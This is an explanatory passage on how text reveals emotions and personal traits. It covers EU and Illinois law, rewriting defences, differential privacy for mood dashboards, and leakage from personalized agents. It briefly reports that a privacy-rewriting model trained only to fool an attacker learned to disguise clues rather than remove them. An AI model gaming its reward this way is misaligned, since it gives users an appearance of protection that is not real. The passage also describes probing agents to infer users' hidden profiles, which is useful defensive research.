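An earlier case under the GDPR suggests how regulators might deal with text. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank, which had used AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees in recorded calls, and ordered it to stop. The authority also held that employees' interests had to be considered separately because of their subordinate position, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

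The authority treated the data as ordinary personal data and did not classify it as biometric, so its reasoning could also apply to written messages. But under the GDPR a regulator has to weigh the interests in each case, whereas with a ban a company knows in advance that it may not buy the product.

### Laws that do cover text

EU countries may give workers more protection than the AI Act does, so any of them could ban employers from inferring emotions from text. The EU's Platform Work Directive already does this for people who get work through an app, such as delivery riders. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. Platforms may not use automated systems to process data about these workers' emotional or psychological state, or about their private conversations. The rule is not limited to biometric data, so a delivery company may not analyse riders' chats for signs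 of anger.

Illinois has a similar rule for therapists. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 bars licensed therapists from allowing AI to "detect emotions or mental states". The law does not limit this to faces or voices, so a therapist who asked a language model to look for depression in a client's messages would appear to break it.

The Illinois rule applies to therapy, where a trained professional could check the software's guess by talking to the client, but it does not stop an employer from making the same guess about the same person. The European directive better addresses the imbalance of power because it restricts the company that assigns the work and can cut off a rider's income. It also shows that legislators can write a ban that covers text without banning every use of sentiment analysis.

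## Hiding or blurring what text reveals

Where the law lets an organisation analyse people's writing, two technical safeguards can limit what it learns. Writers can change a text before anyone else sees it, or the organisation can report results only for groups. Both safeguards remove information that the reader sometimes needs.

### Rewriting by hand

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested how well people can hide personal details from a language model. They showed each of 240 US adults four short comments by invented authors. A model could infer one trait from each comment: the author's age, sex, education, income, occupation, relationship status, location or place of birth. Participants first guessed which traits a model could infer. The researchers then revealed the answer and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide the trait while keeping its meaning.

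Participants spotted the trait 48% of the time, when random answers would have scored 40%. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Only 28% of their rewrites stopped a model from inferring the trait, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's, which it produced from a simple instruction and the same information. Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal details, succeeded with 24% when it used placeholders and 12% when it used vaguer words. Those figures exclude the 22% of comments in which it found nothing to replace. Its makers designed it to catch explicit details such as names, rather than indirect clues.

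Most failed rewrites changed the wording but kept the revealing detail. One invented author, a taxi driver, wrote that people "respected me driving them around more" after turning 30. A participant changed this to giving people "rides", which still pointed to the job. ChatGPT removed the driving altogether. ChatGPT did worse with a comment about the ghost of an executed monarch in Munich's Residenz. It called the building "a famous palace", which could still be identified because few famous palaces have such a ghost. A participant hid the city by replacing the palace with a "local ghost story spot" and the monarch with a man.

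The researchers classified 124 of the rewrites by strategy. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and worked in 37% of cases. Deleting the clue worked in 63%, replacing it with something more general in 67%, and making the text ambiguous in 71%. These rates are useful only for comparing strategies, because the researchers tried to pick equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites. The figure for ambiguity also comes from only 14 rewrites.

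Hiding a trait is probably harder in real life, where nobody tells writers which trait their text reveals. Some rewrites that hid the trait also lost the point of the comment. One commenter joked that every hidden spot downtown turns out to be on Instagram already. The rewrite, "People on social media know a lot of places", concealed the commenter's age but removed the joke.

### Rewriting in rounds against a second model

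Software can find the clues that reveal a trait by having one model guess the trait from the text and give its reasons and confidence. A second model edits the text to remove the clues, and a further check compares the edited text with the original for meaning and readability. The process repeats until the first model can infer nothing more or the program reaches a set number of rounds.

*AgentStealth* (2025) gives the example of an author who mentions "travelling with my husband". The first rewrite changed this to "a partner", and the attacking model still inferred a relationship. After another revision, the model found only general remarks about the value of relationships. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) makes the feedback more precise by measuring which words the attacking model attended to most. The rewriting model receives those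 words and a step-by-step explanation of the guess.

In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained one small model for all these roles. They tested it on 723 comments by invented authors and 500 harder texts, and used a stronger model to infer the same eight traits as in *Beyond PII*.

| | Traits inferred correctly, main set | Meaning kept (0 to 1) | Traits inferred correctly, harder set | Meaning kept (0 to 1) |
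|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62% | 1.00 | 78% | 1.00 |
| Rewritten, best balance | 26% | 0.61 | 38% | 0.48 |
| Rewritten, most private | 20% | 0.42 | 33% | 0.36 |

For comparison, rewriting in rounds with Claude Haiku 4.5 left 37% of traits exposed in the main set and 45% in the harder one, but kept more of the meaning (0.76 and 0.68). A language model scored meaning, so these scores are rough. The same judge rated the small model's texts as highly readable throughout, so a writer could easily approve a fluent message that no longer says what they meant.

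The averages also conceal differences between traits. In the main set, rewriting almost always hid the author's location but barely affected guesses about income, which were 56% correct before and 54% correct at the most private setting.

Such a defence can appear to work when it doesn't. In one experiment, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh rewarded the model only when the attacker's guess was wrong. The model learned to leave the clue in place and disguise it just enough to fool the attacker it had trained against, and a stronger attacker recovered more of the traits in the harder texts. The final version therefore also penalises confident wrong guesses, which pushes the model to delete the clue, though a text posted today could still face a much better attacker in five years.

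### Why a mood is harder to hide than a birthplace

None of these tests covered emotion. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh say their results may not apply to traits such as health or political views, and anyone wanting to protect those traits would have to retrain the model.

Soumik, Hasan and Shahid (2025), in *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy*, did test emotion. Apple's tools can rewrite a message in a friendly, professional or concise style. The researchers applied them to 40 short texts for each emotion and then ran emotion classifiers on the results. These are the accuracies for one classifier, BERT, on a set of tweets:

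| Emotion | Original | Concise | Friendly | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 95% | 88% | 45% | 35% |
| Sadness | 100% | 83% | 63% | 49% |
| Fear | 100% | 88% | 50% | 68% |
| Joy | 100% | 93% | 75% | 83% |

Changing the tone clearly confused this classifier, but the study is weak evidence that the tools protect anyone. The researchers took some of the tweets from the data used to train the classifiers, which may explain the near-perfect scores on the originals. They also tested GPT-4o, which is closer to what an employer would use today, but its accuracy on angry tweets was exactly 13.5% whichever tool had rewritten them. Its scores for sadness, love, joy and fear were also identical across tools, which suggests a mistake in the data. The study also didn't measure whether the rewritten messages kept their meaning.

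That omission matters because a mood is often the reason for writing. An author's birthplace is usually incidental to a comment about food, so removing it loses little. But suppose an employee writes to a manager, "I can't do another weekend of this", and a tool changes it to "I would welcome a review of the weekend rota." The edit may hide the employee's distress from the manager as well as from monitoring software. If the message were a suicidal person's plea to a chatbot, the same kind of edit could prevent the company's software from offering a helpline.

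*Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style* (2026) found this flattening in tools that add randomness to a text to protect its author. The tools often turned involved, persuasive writing into "sterile and informational reports". The system in *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) lowers emotional intensity on purpose, to protect readers from manipulative text. It instructs a language model to preserve facts, names and numbers, then checks whether the new version contradicts the old one. That check would catch a changed date, but it could easily pass the polite request about the rota because the request doesn't contradict the original.

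Rewriting therefore suits public posts much better than messages to a friend, since the writer may want strangers to get the facts without the feeling. Rewriting also does nothing if the software reads the first draft, as an Arizona school's system did when it flagged a boy's unsent email.

### How a team average exposes one person

Employers can instead leave the messages unchanged and report only average mood scores, as some workplace dashboards do. But two averages can reveal one person's score. Suppose ten people average 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. One person leaves, and the other nine, whose scores have not changed, average 0.30. The first total was 10 × 0.20 = 2.0 and the second is 9 × 0.30 = 2.7, so the person who left scored 2.0 − 2.7 = −0.70.

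A rule against reporting on groups smaller than eight would not help, since both groups are large enough. If the dashboard can filter staff by age or job, the manager can also work out someone's score without waiting for a resignation. For example, comparing the whole team with everyone under 60 reveals the score of its only older member. This gives the exact score because both results come from the same week, while a comparison before and after a departure would be less accurate in real data because the other scores would also change from week to week.

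### Differential privacy

Differential privacy defends against this subtraction by adding random noise to each figure before release. The US standards agency NIST sponsors the main guide to judging such systems, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). In an earlier draft, NIST describes the promise as follows: the chance of any outcome is about the same whether or not you contribute your data. A privacy parameter, written ε (epsilon), defines "about the same". For every possible report,

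chance of that report with your real score ≤ e^ε × chance of it with any other score in its place.

With ε = 1, the two chances can differ by a factor of at most 2.7. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise.

*A glossary of differential privacy terms* explains the usual way to add noise to an average, the Laplace mechanism. It draws a random number that is most likely to be near zero, and sets the typical size of that number according to how much one person can change the result. If scores run from −1 to 1, replacing one person's score can change the total by at most 2, and so the average of *n* people by at most 2/*n*. The noise scale is that figure divided by ε:

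noise scale = 2 / (*n* × ε).

About 95% of the time, the noise is less than three times this scale.

| People in the group | Noise scale at ε = 1 | 95% of reports fall within |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | ±0.60 |
| 100 | 0.02 | ±0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | ±0.006 |

If the manager now tries the same subtraction, it multiplies the noise in the two averages by ten and nine. The estimated score of the person who left has a standard deviation of 4 on a scale only 2 units wide, so it could easily come out as +3 or −5. But the noise also makes the team's average almost useless. A true fall from 0.20 to 0.10 might worry a good manager, yet with ten people the noise is larger than that fall in about 61% of reports. With a thousand people, noise that large would almost never occur.

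A small team's average cannot be both accurate and private because each person contributes so much to it. In a team of ten, noise that hides one person's effect also hides changes of similar size in the team's average. Raising ε to 10 would cut the noise scale to 0.02 but leave almost no privacy guarantee, because changing one person's data could then change the probability of a given result by a factor of about 22,000.

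NIST warns that noise affects small groups more than large ones and can create or amplify bias. A company might see that its 2,000 office staff are content but miss misery among its 12 night cleaners, so it would do better to ask the cleaners.

Frequent reports make the problem worse because the privacy losses add up. Weekly reports at ε = 1 would total ε = 52 in a year. To keep the yearly total at 1, the company would have to make the noise in each report 52 times larger, giving a noise scale of about 0.1 even for a thousand people. Quarterly reports would need a scale of only 0.008. A dashboard that showed a change of mood within 20 minutes, as Aware's founder said his product could, would quickly exceed any reasonable limit.

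Noise in the published figures does not protect the scores behind them. If the employer holds each person's score, an administrator can look it up and a hacker can steal it. Employees' own devices could add noise before sending anything, so nobody would have to trust the employer. But with a thousand people and ε = 1, the typical error in the average would then be about 30 times larger.

The guarantee also protects individuals but not the group. If most workers at a warehouse are angry about pay, an accurate average will show it whether or not any one of them took part, so the noise would not stop an employer from using mood data against a union.

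### Which inferences users accept

Neither safeguard involves asking people which conclusions about them they would mind. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users this question. They built a tool that read each person's chat history and showed what a language model might infer from it, with links to the messages behind each inference. Each person rated about twelve inferences. They chose half themselves, and the tool chose the other half by taking the most sensitive of those that remained.

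Participants thought 77% of the 215 inferences were accurate. One participant said, "Oh, my God, it knows," when she read that she might be socially isolated. Participants were more curious than upset, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising.

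People's comfort with an inference depended heavily on who would use it. Average comfort was 3.75 if the chatbot company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to choose ads, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. People were most protective of inferences about relationships and least protective of those about interests. Some feared that advertisers would exploit health problems or other weak points.

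They wanted to be able to correct or delete wrong inferences. One complained that the system had treated a single request as a lasting habit. When an inference was accurate but private, some were content for the company to keep it if nobody else could use it. Others wanted inferences from a passing task to expire, or wanted to approve each transfer to an outside company. Monteiro and colleagues argue that rewriting messages cannot replace these controls, because people often have to reveal something to get a useful answer and may still object to a permanent profile based on it.

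The participants were few, young and familiar with AI, and because they agreed to run their chat history through a research tool, they were probably less worried about privacy than most people. They were also judging a service they had chosen, so their high comfort scores do not apply to employees and pupils, who have not chosen their monitoring software.

### Profiles that show in an agent's choices

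An AI agent's behaviour may reveal a user's profile even when access to the profile is strictly limited. Many agents condense what they learn about a user into a hidden profile, which guides how they book, recommend or reply. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, showed that an outsider who deals with the agent can work out part of the profile from its choices. For example, if an agent chooses vegetarian options both at a restaurant and for a catered event, though nobody mentioned diet, its user is probably vegetarian. Their method makes ordinary requests like these and keeps only the explanations that fit the agent's behaviour.

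In tests on simulated users, the method's guesses matched the profiles with an F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for the best earlier attack. The researchers also tested the method on memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using 20 facts they had confirmed each service had stored. With at most three requests per fact, the average score was 0.50. These figures measure how much stored information leaks, not how much a service stores.

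The facts were mainly preferences and circumstances, so the study did not test whether moods leak in the same way. In the closest case, an agent recommended an aquarium because calm, watery places helped its user to focus. If an agent made choices based on a stored note that its user was lonely or anxious, a scammer in contact with the agent might be able to infer this from the agent's choices, without reading any of the user's messages.

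After 16 follow-up requests, two defences that screened each reply separately had let through about 65% and 90% of what an undefended agent revealed. A third compared each choice with what the agent would have done without the profile, and withheld choices that revealed too much. It cut the average score to 0.19 but made the agent less useful, since the choices that reveal a preference are often the ones that satisfy it. A simpler option for moods is not to store them unless the user asks.

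### Processing on the user's own device

A rewriting tool that sends a private message to a company's server exposes the message to that company. Running the model on the user's own device avoids this. The small model built by Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh can run entirely on the device, at about 1% of the cost of the GPT-4o model that produced its training examples. But a full round took 13.8 seconds, compared with 3.4 to 5.6 seconds for online systems, so the maximum of five rounds would take over a minute for a single comment. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that some methods that rewrite in rounds are prone to "utility collapse" on small local models, meaning that they ruin the text.

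A system described as running "on the device" may not do all its processing there. Soumik and colleagues explain that Apple runs a small model on its phones and computers and sends more complicated tasks to its own servers. Users would need to know whether a message about, say, a panic attack is being handled on their device or on Apple's servers.

Local processing protects a message only until the user sends it. The recipient, or the recipient's employer, can then analyse it with any model. The device may also belong to someone other than the user. Software on a school laptop could read a pupil's diary and alert the school that the pupil seems suicidal, even if the text never left the machine.
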